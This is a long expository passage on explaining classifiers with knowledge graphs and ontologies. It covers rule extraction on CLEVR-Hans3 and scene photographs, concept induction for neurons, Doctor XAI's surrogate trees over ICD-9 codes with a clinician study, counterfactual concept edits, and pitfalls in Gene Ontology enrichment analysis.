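With 4,000 cases, KGrules-H and RuleMatrix both reproduced the network's classifications perfectly, but a reader would have to go through about 142 conditions in the KGrules-H rules and only 10 in the RuleMatrix rules. KGrules-H starts from complete descriptions of the mushrooms and drops only the properties that differ, so a rule keeps every property its mushrooms share, relevant or not. This also explains its poor result with 100 cases, where all its errors were mushrooms that the rules did not cover.

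RuleMatrix is the better choice here if the features are already readable. The team presents the comparison as a benchmark and intends KGrules-H for cases with richer descriptions, such as images.

### Recovering a planted bias

CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of computer-generated images of coloured shapes, designed to test whether a method can detect bias in a classifier. Two of its three classes have a misleading pattern in the training images:

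| Class | Definition | Pattern in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

The validation images have the same patterns, but in the test images the large cubes of class 1 can be any colour, as *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) explains. Liartis and colleagues trained a network that was 99.4% accurate on the validation images. It correctly classified only 118 of the 750 test images in class 1 and put 511 of the others in class 2.

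They used the 2,250 test images as the explanation dataset. This choice was essential, because among the training images of class 1, "a large cube" and "a large grey cube" describe exactly the same pictures. The rules with the greatest overlap were:

| Class | Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 2 | A metal cube and a small metal object | 0.78 | 0.80 |
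| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The search recovered the bias in class 1. The rule it found includes the grey cube and covers 83 of the 125 images that the network put in the class, and none from outside it. The team removed the conditions one at a time to see which mattered. Without "grey", the rule covered 108 of the 125 images but also 547 from outside the class. Without the large metal object, it covered 93 of the 125 and still none from outside.

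The search had therefore missed a shorter and better rule. A metal cube or cylinder satisfies the extra condition without a third shape, so the condition excluded only images in which every large object was rubber. The improved rule still leaves 32 of the 125 images unexplained. The best rule that covers all 125 requires only a large cube of any colour, which suggests that the network sometimes assigned images to class 1 without a large grey cube.

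No reported rule for class 2 includes a small metal sphere, so the search did not recover the second bias. This is probably because the bias had little effect on the network, which recognised 736 of the 750 test images in class 2 even though their small spheres no longer had to be metal. Liartis and colleagues conclude that the network relied more on colour and shape than on material.

The class 3 rule matches the true definition but has two exceptions. Both are class 3 images that the network put in class 1, and both contain a large grey cube. A user who saw only correct rules would have missed this clue. The best correct rule for class 3 involves five objects and covers only 42% of the images that the network put in the class.

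### Photographs and handwritten digits

The next test used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two classes it confused most were "desert sand" and "desert road". Liartis and colleagues ran it on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs whose objects and relations have labels from WordNet. They kept the 273 photographs that the network put in either class.

The rule with the greatest overlap for "desert road" was that the photograph shows an animal, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. For "desert sand", the rule was that it shows a road and an "instrumentality", a WordNet category that includes vehicles, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.56, so the two classes looked almost swapped. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the network supported these associations in many photographs but not all. The team suspects that some of the training photographs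 were mislabeled.

These rules only distinguish between the two desert classes, because the explanation dataset contains no photographs that the network put in the other 363 classes. It would be wrong to tell a user that the network labels pictures of animals "desert road", since a photograph of a dog on a sofa also shows an animal.

WordNet's broad categories also made some rules awkward. One correct rule for "desert road", which covers 16 photographs, requires a field, a natural object, a giraffe, a body part and a woody plant. A rule for "desert sand" includes "communication", which probably refers to road signs or number plates.

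The team had no existing descriptions of the handwritten digits, so they used software to detect the lines in 250 images and record each line's angle, length, position and crossings. They deliberately included oddly drawn digits. The network classified 73% of this set correctly, compared with 99.2% of the standard test images.

The best rule for zero involves six lines. The rule is hard to follow as text but looks like a zero when drawn. It also covers a six that the network misclassified as a zero, probably because the six's loop reaches the top of the image. The rule with the greatest overlap for five leaves out the positions of several lines, so the team could not draw it and judged it unusable.

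The method failed almost completely on the digit one, where its best correct rule covers 2 of the 30 images that the network labelled as ones. Many ones are a single stroke, and other digits contain a similar stroke, so a good rule would have to specify that there are no other lines. These queries cannot express negation, and a line missing from the description counts as unknown rather than absent. Treating missing information as unknown is an advantage for the cough patients, because a doctor may have overlooked a patient's dyspnoea.

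### Learning class expressions

Class expression learning also compares positive cases in a class with negative cases outside it, but its description-logic expressions can use "or" and "not" as well as "and". For example, ∀contains.¬Floor means "contains no floors". Such expressions could describe the digit 1 as a single line, provided the software treats the list of lines as complete. But the basic logic cannot refer back to an object that appeared earlier in the expression, so unlike a query, it cannot express that three lines all cross one another.

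In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017), Sarker, Xie and colleagues used a program called DL-Learner to find rules describing which photographs had a given scene label. They had linked the objects listed for each photograph to SUMO, a general ontology with about 25,000 terms. The scene labels came from the dataset, and the researchers assumed for the demonstration that a neural network had produced them. The results therefore show that the search can work, but provide no information about a real network. Seeliger and colleagues' survey incorrectly describes the labels as a network's output.

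The first experiment used three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positive cases and three of indoor warehouses as negative cases. DL-Learner returned ten expressions that separated the two groups perfectly, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no ceiling". With only six photographs, some of these may fit by chance.

Two other experiments show how the result depends on the ontology and the descriptions. The rule "contains neither furniture nor industrial supply" distinguished warehouses from workrooms. It held even for warehouses full of shelves, because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. The rule "contains a sentient agent" distinguished markets from warehouses and workrooms only because the annotators had left out a man driving a forklift in one of the warehouses.

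DL-Learner was also too slow for large ontologies, because it calls a reasoner to test every candidate expression. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) presents a faster program, ECII, which calls the reasoner once and then checks candidates with simple set operations. The table shows the time each program took and the share of cases its expressions sorted correctly.

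| Task | Axioms in the ontology | DL-Learner | ECII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 4,666 | 0.1 seconds, 100% | 5.5 seconds, 79% |
| Scenes, medium ontology | 7,300 | 983 seconds, 100% | 21 seconds, 67% |
| Scenes, larger ontology | 12,193 | 4,500 seconds (the time limit), 38% | 51 seconds, 94% |

DL-Learner sometimes does better than ECII. In the first task, it immediately found the one-word answer "guilty", which ECII missed. In the last task, however, it ran out of time, and its best answer was "contains something". *Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (2021) trains a neural network to translate sets of examples directly into expressions, which avoids the search.

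Later work applies the same idea to individual neurons inside a network. The positive cases are images that strongly activate a neuron, and the negative cases are images that barely activate it. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) draws the labels for neurons from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) tested such labels on new images from the web. It confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier, and 29 of these also passed a statistical test. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on images of crosswalks and 0 on other images. For one of the "cars" neurons, the medians were 1.58 and 1.03, a difference that could be due to chance.

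Such labels do not always use an expert's vocabulary. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, linked neurons to measured image properties, such as edge and texture statistics. On images held back for testing, they confirmed 27.4% of 48,013 links between a neuron and a property. These links may help a developer investigate why a crop classifier relies on the background, but they would be of little use to a farmer.

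*EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compared methods that explain a graph neural network using logical expressions with methods that select the relevant part of its input graph. The logical methods did well on complex, structured data, but the selected subgraphs had higher fidelity to the network.

### Do these rules explain the classifier?

The classifier in the cough example processes sound and has no input called "sore throat". It may have selected patients 3, 4 and 5 because of some feature of the recordings that no doctor would name. Liartis and colleagues concede that they have no formal guarantee of a link between the concepts in a rule and whatever the classifier uses. A reviewer raised the same objection in the published exchange about their paper, writing that in one sense the results "are not explanations of the black-box model". On this view, the method lets experts rationalise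 the output in their own terms.

The researchers acknowledge that someone else had proposed the term "summary of predictions" for such methods, but they keep "explanation", mainly for consistency with the literature. They also argue that a short, precise rule is some evidence of a connection, provided the developer built the explanation dataset with possible biases in mind. The grey cube example supports this argument, since the search found a pattern that the researchers already knew was in the training data. The desert rules also have some support, but it comes from the heatmaps, which required access to the inside of the network.

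The team also sees an advantage in keeping the concepts separate from the features, because users can choose what to check the classifier for. In *Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers Using Knowledge Graphs*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Dervakos and colleagues (2024) add that the same classifier can be explained at different levels for different users. A doctor might want a rule about lung findings, while a developer might want one about the length or quality of the recordings.

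These rules are more accurately called summaries of predictions, but they can still be useful. A doctor who learns that the classifier selected every patient with a sore throat and a lung finding can judge whether that rule is sensible. But before applying the rule to a sixth patient, someone would have to examine the patient and write down the findings, because the recording alone does not supply them.

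## Explaining one prediction with a medical hierarchy

Many hospital models take diagnosis codes as input, and those codes already belong to a medical hierarchy. Software can therefore delete a group of related diagnoses from a patient's record and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes. The same test isn't possible with a cough recording, because nobody can remove a sore throat from the audio.

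Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, use this to explain one prediction at a time. They apply it to Doctor AI, a neural network that takes a patient's past hospital visits in order and predicts the diagnoses at the next visit. Each past visit is a set of codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The predictions are broader, with 272 groups of codes to choose from. The method has five steps:

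1. Find the real patients whose histories are most like this patient's, using distances in the ICD-9 hierarchy.
2. Make synthetic patients by deleting related diagnoses from those histories.
3. Run the model on the synthetic patients.
4. Convert each history to a row of numbers and train a decision tree to copy the model's predictions.
5. Follow the original patient's path through the tree and read off the conditions as a rule.

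The tree is a surrogate, like Trepan's, but it only has to match the model's predictions for patients similar to this one. Doctor XAI alters the histories of similar patients rather than the patient's own, because the model might give every altered copy of one patient the same prediction, and a tree couldn't learn from those copies what changes the prediction.

### Measuring how alike two patients are

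Acidosis (276.2) and mixed acid-base disorder (276.4) both come under code 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Above 276 are the group 270–279, the chapter 240–279 and the root of the hierarchy, "disease". Doctor XAI compares codes by their Wu-Palmer similarity:

similarity(a, b) = 2 × d(L, root) / [d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2 × d(L, root)]

L is the lowest ancestor that the two codes share, and d counts the steps between two points in the hierarchy. Here L is 276, which is three steps from the root and one step from each code:

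(2 × 3) / (1 + 1 + 2 × 3) = 6/8 = 0.75

Acidosis and oesophagitis (530.1) share only the root, so their similarity is 0. A method that only checks whether two codes are identical would treat acidosis as equally different from both.

The distance between two visits is the smallest total penalty for editing one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code adds 1 minus the similarity of the two codes, so changing acidosis to the mixed disorder adds 0.25. Inserting or deleting a code adds 1. Dynamic time warping then compares whole histories by lining up the visits and letting one visit match several. Two patients can therefore count as similar even if the same illness took three visits for one and five for the other.

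The edit distance depends on the order of the codes, although their order within a visit has no meaning. Unless the software sorts the codes first, the lists "acidosis, oesophagitis" and "oesophagitis, acidosis" would be 2 apart, the same distance as two lists of two codes with none in common.

The hierarchy also misses some close medical relationships. ICD-9 puts diabetes in the chapter on endocrine diseases but puts polyneuropathy in diabetes, a form of nerve damage, in the chapter on the nervous system. Their similarity is 0, even though diabetes causes the nerve damage.

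### Masking related diagnoses together

To make a synthetic patient, the software picks a code at random and deletes every code in the history that starts with the same three digits. Panigutti and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who had four visits. If the software picks 276.4, the history changes as follows:

| Visit | Original codes | After masking family 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | None |
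| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

The history contains seven different codes. Keeping or deleting each one gives 2⁷ = 128 versions, counting the original. But the codes belong to only three families, 276, 507 and 530, so masking whole families leaves 2³ = 8 versions.

Masking a family can also reveal an effect that deleting its members one at a time would miss. If the software deleted only acidosis, the mixed acid-base disorder would still be in the record and might keep the prediction almost unchanged. Deleting both shows how much the model depends on acid-base problems in general.

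However, masking removes all the codes in a family together, so the masked copies of this patient cannot show which code the model used. The tree still splits on single codes, so it might name acidosis when the model relied on 276.1, the code for abnormally dilute blood. Other patients in the sample may have one code without the other, which would help tell the codes apart, but it is safer to delete only the named code from the original record and run the model again.

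Panigutti and colleagues expect masked patients to be more realistic than randomly generated ones because the hierarchy accounts for how diagnoses are related. Masked patients can still be unrealistic, however. The one in the example has a hospital visit with no diagnosis, and masking diabetes would leave in place any polyneuropathy it caused. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also use domain knowledge to build synthetic cases, and they involve experts earlier, when developers structure the data and design the features.

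### Turning visits into numbers

An ordinary decision tree cannot process a sequence of visits, so the software gives each code a score. A code gets 0.5 for appearing in the last visit, plus 0.25 for appearing in the visit before that, and the amount keeps halving for earlier visits. Acidosis appears in the first and last of the four visits above, so its score is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625.

For a history of known length, each pattern of visits has a different score, so the score shows exactly when a diagnosis appeared. The tree's conditions then look like "score for acidosis > 0.375", which a doctor cannot interpret without knowing how the scores are calculated.

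### How faithfully the trees copy the model

The 2020 evaluation used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Panigutti and colleagues explained the model's ten highest-ranked diagnosis groups for each of 1,000 patients. Because each prediction contains several diagnoses, they measured fidelity with an F1 score rather than the share of identical predictions. If the tree predicts ten groups and nine of them match the model's ten, its F1 score is 0.9.

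They compared three ways of building the training cases. In the version without the hierarchy, they chose similar patients by shared codes and made synthetic cases by drawing each score at random from a normal distribution. In a mixed version, they used the hierarchy to choose the patients but not to alter them.

| Similar patients chosen by | Synthetic cases made by | Fidelity, 10 patients | 30 patients | 50 patients |
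|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Masking families | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Hierarchy | Random scores | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Shared codes | Random scores | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With 10 similar patients, the full method scored 0.89, against 0.77 without the hierarchy. With 50, the difference almost disappeared.

In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues repeated the comparison on MIMIC-IV, using 1,000 patients with common heart conditions. With 10 similar patients, fidelity was 0.90 with the hierarchy and 0.80 without it. MIMIC-IV is larger than the first database, but it comes from the same hospital and covers some of the same years.

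Both evaluations scored each method on the same kind of synthetic cases it was trained on. Trees trained on masked patients were tested on predicting the model's output for other masked patients, and trees trained on random scores were tested on other random cases. A higher score could therefore mean that the tree was better or that its test was easier.

The 2020 results make it possible to separate the two, because Panigutti and colleagues also trained trees on the real patients alone, without synthetic cases. The first two methods in the table choose the same real patients, so these trees should be the same apart from any randomness in training. With 10 patients, they scored 0.81 on masked cases and 0.70 on random ones, so the masked cases were easier by 0.11.

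The total difference between those two methods was 0.16, so most of it may come from the test. This is plausible because a masked patient differs from a real one in only one family of diagnoses, whereas the random method changes every score at once. The same problem affects the comparisons of 0.89 with 0.77 and 0.90 with 0.80, although the published averages do not show by how much. A fair comparison would test all the trees on the same cases, preferably real patients left out of training.

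Panigutti and colleagues also checked whether the tree gave the original patient the same prediction as the model. In 2020, every method that used synthetic cases scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on this measure, called "hit". The measure counts agreement on all 272 groups, most of which neither the tree nor the model predicts. If the model predicted ten groups and the tree predicted ten different ones, they would still agree on the other 252, for a score of 0.93.

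The model itself was also weak on MIMIC-III. Its ten highest-ranked groups included 35.0% of the diagnoses that patients received at the next visit, compared with 38.3% for a baseline that listed the most frequent diagnoses from earlier visits. With 30 groups, the model outperformed the baseline, 63.1% to 49.1%.

Panigutti and colleagues reply that predictive performance was not their goal, which is reasonable for a test of fidelity. But the explanations covered the same ten-item lists on which the model did worse than the baseline, so a doctor would have had little reason to act on them. With ten groups, the model found 48% of the diagnoses on MIMIC-IV, but the 2023 paper gives no baseline.

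### How wording changes a rule

The 2023 version of Doctor XAI converts rules into sentences. The software rounds each limit in a rule to a multiple of 0.25, then looks up the matching phrase. In one example, the model predicts an acute myocardial infarction, or heart attack, for a patient who has had an angioplasty to widen a coronary artery.

| Original condition | Rounded condition | Wording | A patient who fits the wording but not the original |
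|---|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty > 0.3125 | ≥ 0.25 | Diagnosed at least once in the last two visits | Recorded only at the second-to-last visit: 0.25 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis > 0.375 | ≥ 0.25 | Diagnosed at least once in the last two visits | Diagnosed only at the second-to-last visit: 0.25 |
| Polyneuropathy in diabetes ≤ 0.34375 | < 0.5 | Not diagnosed in the last visit | Diagnosed at the two visits before the last: 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 |

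The rounding loosened all three conditions. For example, a patient with polyneuropathy at the two visits before the last one fits the sentence, but that patient's value of 0.375 is above the limit of 0.34375, so the patient would follow a different path through the tree.

Panigutti and colleagues round the limits to looser values to make them easier to interpret. Each rounded condition still holds for the patient being explained, but the rounded rule covers more patients than the original. The fidelity scores apply to the tree with its original limits. A developer could measure the effect of rounding by applying the rounded rule to the synthetic patients and counting how often its prediction matches the model's.

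Some of this loss is unnecessary. For patients with up to five visits, the polyneuropathy condition can be translated exactly as "not diagnosed in the last visit, and diagnosed in at most one of the two visits before it". This is longer than the published wording, but a doctor could easily follow it.

One of the stock phrases can be wrong. If the limit rounds up to 1, the software prints that the disease "was not consistently diagnosed for enough visits". Every score is below 1, so this condition excludes nobody. A patient diagnosed at all three of their visits has a score of 0.875 and could still get this sentence.

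The polyneuropathy condition could also mislead a doctor who reads it correctly. The absence of a diabetic complication supports the prediction, which seems odd because diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack. The condition is in the rule only because it helped the tree separate the model's predictions for a small group of similar patients, not because polyneuropathy protects the heart.

### The study with healthcare providers

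Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues tested the explanations online with 41 healthcare providers, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant looked at the histories of two similar patients and estimated the chance that each would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the model's suggestion and could revise their estimate. The suggestion came with an explanation for only one of the two patients, and the researchers randomised the order.

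The explanation screen showed each past diagnosis as a dot on a timeline. Relevant diagnoses were blue, irrelevant ones were grey, and yellow dots marked missing diagnoses that would supposedly have changed the suggestion. A written version of the rule appeared beside the timeline.

The main measure was the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moved as a share of the distance to the model's suggestion:

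weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |suggestion − first estimate|

The model predicted a heart attack for both patients, which counted as a suggestion of 100%. Someone who went from 40% to 60% therefore had a weight of 20/60 = 0.33.

| Measure | Suggestion alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight of advice | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Change in confidence | No significant difference | No significant difference |
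| Stated trust in the system | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Intention to use the system | No significant difference | No significant difference |

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same pattern for 28 participants, who appear to be part of the later group of 41. Among the 28, the median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it, so at least half ignored the suggestion when it came alone.

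Participants shifted their estimates more when the suggestion came with an explanation, but they did not report more trust in the system. Panigutti and colleagues interpret the larger shifts as a sign of implicit trust and suggest that participants may not have noticed the influence. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, because participants followed the explained suggestion more even though they found the explanation unsatisfactory.

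The study cannot show whether that influence improved decisions. The researchers used only patients whose heart attacks the model had predicted correctly, so moving towards 100% was always an improvement. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction might have moved people just as far. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations in words led to over-reliance among 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays.

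The formula also ignores the direction of a change. Someone who lowered an estimate from 40% to 20% after seeing the suggestion would get the same 0.33 as someone who raised it from 40% to 60%. The study also did not test an explanation made without the hierarchy, so it does not show whether the hierarchy contributed to the effect or whether any plausible list of relevant diagnoses would have had the same effect.

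The comments were more useful for improving the design. Almost all participants preferred to have an explanation, but many found this one slow to read and overloaded. They disliked the ICD-9 codes and wanted plain text. One wrote, "It is not an explanation, it just highlights the higher risk codes". Others asked for the chance of a heart attack as a percentage, the system's success rate, the time between visits, and the patient's age, weight and family history.

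Some of these requests concern the model more than the interface. The study's version of Doctor AI used only diagnosis codes, not the time between visits, so the interface could show the patient's age only as background. The team could not add a measure of uncertainty because the system did not provide one.

The redesign shows information in stages. A doctor first sees a list of patients with their predicted risk, then can open a patient's basic details, a written explanation without codes, a timeline of the relevant diagnoses and finally the full history. Codes appear only when the doctor points at a diagnosis in the full history. Ten members of the research team judged the new version easier to use than the old one, but healthcare providers have not yet tested it. The staged layout does not correct the rounded limits in the text.

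### Counterfactuals from ontology edits

The yellow dots in the first interface are a kind of counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the model to give another output. In the heart-attack example, the missing diagnosis is polyneuropathy. The tree shows that a patient with polyneuropathy at the last visit would follow a different path, but that path might also end in "heart attack". To check whether the prediction would change, a developer can add the polyneuropathy code to the patient's last visit and run the model again.

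Other methods search directly for counterfactuals, usually the smallest change to the input that alters the output. *Choose your Data Wisely* (2023) points out that, for an image, this may be an invisible change to a few pixels. It argues for measuring the size of a change by its meaning instead.

*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses an ontology to explain a single prediction. The method starts from an explanation dataset, like the one for the cough rules, and looks for edits that turn one case's description into that of a case in another class. An edit can replace, delete or add a concept. It is measured by the number of steps between the two concepts in the hierarchy, with deletion counted as a move to the universal concept at the top.

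In the cough ontology, these edits would have the following costs:

| Edit | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace dry cough with loose cough | Up to cough, down to loose cough | 2 |
| Replace dry cough with dyspnoea | Up to cough and lung finding, down to dyspnoea | 3 |
| Delete sore throat | Up to finding, then the top | 2 |
| Delete dry cough | Up to cough, lung finding and finding, then the top | 4 |

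Patient 4 had a sore throat and a dry cough, and the classifier's output was "seek advice". Two patients had the output "no advice needed". Patient 1 had only a sore throat, so matching Patient 1 requires deleting the dry cough, at a cost of 4. Patient 2 had only dyspnoea, so matching Patient 2 requires replacing the dry cough with dyspnoea (cost 3) and deleting the sore throat (cost 2), for a total of 5. The lower-cost explanation is therefore "had the dry cough been absent, the output would have been 'no advice needed'".

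If the classifier returns scores, the method also divides the change in score by the size of the edits, so a large change from a small edit ranks highest. The explanation can also pass through several intermediate cases on the way to the other class.

How much each edit counts depends on how detailed the ontology is. Deleting a dry cough counts twice as much as deleting a sore throat only because the ontology has more levels for lung findings. Trepan Reloaded has a similar weakness. Filandrianos and colleagues let users change the weight of each step, for instance to penalize an impossible change more heavily, but someone has to choose those weights.

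The method can also summarise many counterfactuals. For each concept, it counts how often the edits add that concept, subtracts how often they remove it, and divides by the number of cases. In the paper's example, a classifier decides whether a picture shows a bedroom or a vet's office. Across three pictures of animals, the edits that lead to "vet's office" add a cat twice and never remove one, so "cat" scores 2/3. They add a human to one picture and remove a human from another, so "human" scores 0. Opposite effects can cancel out in this way, as they can when feature attributions are summed.

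Later work edits more than lists of concepts. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) edits graphs that also record relations, such as which object is on top of another. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) explains why a logical description applies to one individual by finding the smallest edit to the facts about that individual that would make the description no longer apply.

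*Choose your Data Wisely* includes an experiment on a classifier that detects COVID-19 from cough recordings. The edits involved patients' characteristics as well as their symptoms, and they revealed a bias related to sex. This is useful to a developer because a cough recording has no "sex" column that a feature attribution could show. The next step would be to compare the classifier's errors for men and women with the same symptoms.

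However, the paper acknowledges that the edited case cannot be run on the classifier. Changing "dry cough" or "female" in a description does not produce a new recording. The method instead finds another real person whose description differs in that way and who received a different output. The two cases may also differ in background noise, microphone or age, and any of these could be the reason for the different output.

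Doctor AI's inputs are diagnosis codes, so a developer can test a counterfactual such as "had heart failure been absent" by running the model twice on the same patient, once with the heart-failure codes and once without them.

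## Saying what a cluster has in common

Clusters have no names because a clustering algorithm sorts cases into groups that nobody has defined in advance. The algorithm numbers them arbitrarily, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next.

K-means is a common clustering algorithm. The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the cases. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. In the made-up example below, k is 2 and the only features are age and length of stay.

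| Patient | Age | Length of stay | Diagnosis (not a feature) | Cluster if stay is in days | Cluster if stay is in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 days (48 hours) | Pneumonia | 1 | 1 |
| B | 44 | 12 days (288 hours) | Heart failure | 1 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 3 days (72 hours) | Pneumonia | 2 | 1 |
| D | 74 | 11 days (264 hours) | Heart failure | 2 | 2 |

Converting length of stay from days to hours multiplies its differences by 24, so they outweigh the differences in age and the clusters change. "Heart failure" then describes cluster 2 perfectly, although the algorithm never received the diagnoses.

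*KnAC* (2021) describes one way to explain clusters, which is to treat the cluster numbers as classes and train a surrogate model to predict them. Here, a decision tree could separate the clusters by whether the stay is longer than 168 hours. This works if the reader understands the features, but *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* (Davidson and Livanos, 2022) points out that it helps little when the features are the hundreds of dimensions of an embedding. The alternative is to look for an external concept that is more common inside the cluster than outside it, as biologists have done routinely since the early 2000s.

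### Gene Ontology enrichment

A biologist might measure the activity of thousands of genes in many samples, then cluster the genes whose activity rises and falls together. The result is a list of perhaps 100 gene names. To interpret it, biologists usually turn to the Gene Ontology (GO), which describes what genes do. *Nine quick tips for pathway enrichment analysis* (Chicco and Agapito, 2022) explains that GO covers biological processes, molecular functions and cellular components, and links its terms in a directed acyclic graph. A term can therefore have several parents but can never be its own ancestor.

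An enrichment test calculates whether a term is more common in the cluster than luck would explain. Suppose that 200 of 20,000 genes carry the term "DNA repair". A random cluster of 100 genes would contain one of them on average, but this cluster contains 8. The hypergeometric test gives the chance of drawing at least k genes with the term:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed from i = k to the smaller of K and n

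N is the number of genes in the comparison, K is the number that carry the term, and n is the size of the cluster. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each part of the sum is the share of possible clusters of size n in which exactly i genes carry the term. For 8 or more such genes, the total is 0.0000074, or about 7 in a million.

That calculation assumes that any of the 20,000 genes could have ended up in the cluster, but many experiments detect far fewer. If this one could measure only 2,000 genes, and 100 of those carry the term, the calculation gives quite a different result for the same cluster.

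| | All genes | Measurable genes |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in the comparison | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Genes with the term | 200 | 100 |
| Expected in a cluster of 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Found in the cluster | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of 8 or more | 7 in a million | 12% |

The second column is the correct test, because the first mostly shows that the experiment detects DNA-repair genes more easily than other genes, a bias that affects every cluster it could produce.

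The comparison set, or background, matters just as much in real data. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, compared gene activity in leukaemia cells with and without a drug. They found 207 significant pathways using the detected genes as the background. Using all annotated genes instead added 601 false ones.

### Thousands of overlapping terms

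Biologists usually test many terms at once. If they test 10,000 terms on a random cluster and accept any with a probability below 5%, they can expect up to 500 false results. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.000005. The DNA-repair result of 0.0000074 would be above this limit, even with the more favorable background.

Most biologists use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the terms from the smallest probability to the largest and gives the i-th term a limit of i × 0.05 / 10,000. It then accepts every term up to the last one whose probability is within its limit. This is meant to keep false terms to no more than 5% of those accepted, on average. In simulations with randomly chosen genes, Bora and colleagues found an average of 10.4 "significant" pathways without correction and 0.02 with it.

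Even after correction, one finding can appear under several terms, because a gene that carries a term also counts towards every parent of that term. Suppose DNA repair has a parent term that covers 60 more genes, one of which is in the cluster. The parent has 260 genes, 9 of them in the cluster, and its probability is about 6 in a million. The parent looks slightly more significant than DNA repair, but only because it includes the DNA-repair genes.

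To check this, a biologist can set aside the 200 DNA-repair genes and test the parent again. The remaining 92 genes in the cluster include one of the parent's other 60, while chance alone would give 0.28 on average. A cluster of this size would include at least one 24% of the time by chance, so the parent adds nothing beyond DNA repair.

The overlap can change which terms pass. If only its parent scores better, DNA repair ranks second, its limit is 0.00001, and both terms pass. Without the parent, DNA repair would rank first, its limit would halve to 0.000005, and it would fail. A reader should count the two terms as one finding.

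For example, in a tutorial for *MaizeMine*, a database of maize genes, the results for one gene list included "carbonate dehydratase activity", "hydro-lyase activity", "carbon-oxygen lyase activity" and "lyase activity" as separate terms, although each of the first three is a kind of the next. Terms on different branches can also share genes, and enrichment then returns many distinct-sounding terms for the same biology, as *GeneInsight* describes.

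### Errors in published analyses

Many published analyses get the background or the correction wrong, or do not report them. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 235 analyses from 186 open-access articles published in 2019.

- Only 8 of the 197 analyses that compared a gene list with a background described an appropriate background.
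- 43% of analyses did not correct for multiple tests.
- Only 18 of the 235 gave the version of the gene collection, although curators keep adding and merging terms.
- Only 35, or 15%, were free of major problems.

Some of these are failures of reporting, since a team may have used the right background without mentioning it. But when Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets using the whole genome as the background, the results were on average only 44% similar to the correct ones. They also scored 1,630 analyses in a larger sample and found almost no relation between the quality of an analysis and the rank of the journal.

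There is little sign of improvement. Bora and colleagues reported in 2026 that they still see such mistakes "at an alarming rate". *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, from the same year, cites a figure of 75% for the share of papers with flawed methods.

Selective reporting makes these errors harder to notice. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* identified 40 studies that used a biased method to interpret microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. Several discussed only a few appealing terms, so readers were unlikely to know that hundreds of others were equally enriched. An expert who receives a cluster labelled "DNA repair" should therefore ask for the full list of significant terms and the background used to test them.

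### Searching linked data for shared paths

GO enrichment needs a ready-made list of terms for each gene. For other kinds of cases, the useful concept may be several links away in a knowledge graph. *Dedalo* (Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta, 2014) presents a program that follows links outward from each member of a cluster, through connected public datasets known as linked data. Each explanation is a path and the value at its end, such as "author → member of → StoryMaking project".

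Dedalo repeatedly chooses a path to extend, collects the values it leads to and scores each one. The number of paths grows too fast to try them all, so the choice of path matters. The best strategy in most tests was to prefer paths with high entropy, which are those whose values divide the cases into many groups. "Member of" is useless if everyone belongs to the same institute. The score is called weighted relative accuracy:

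score = (H / R) × (B / H − C / R)

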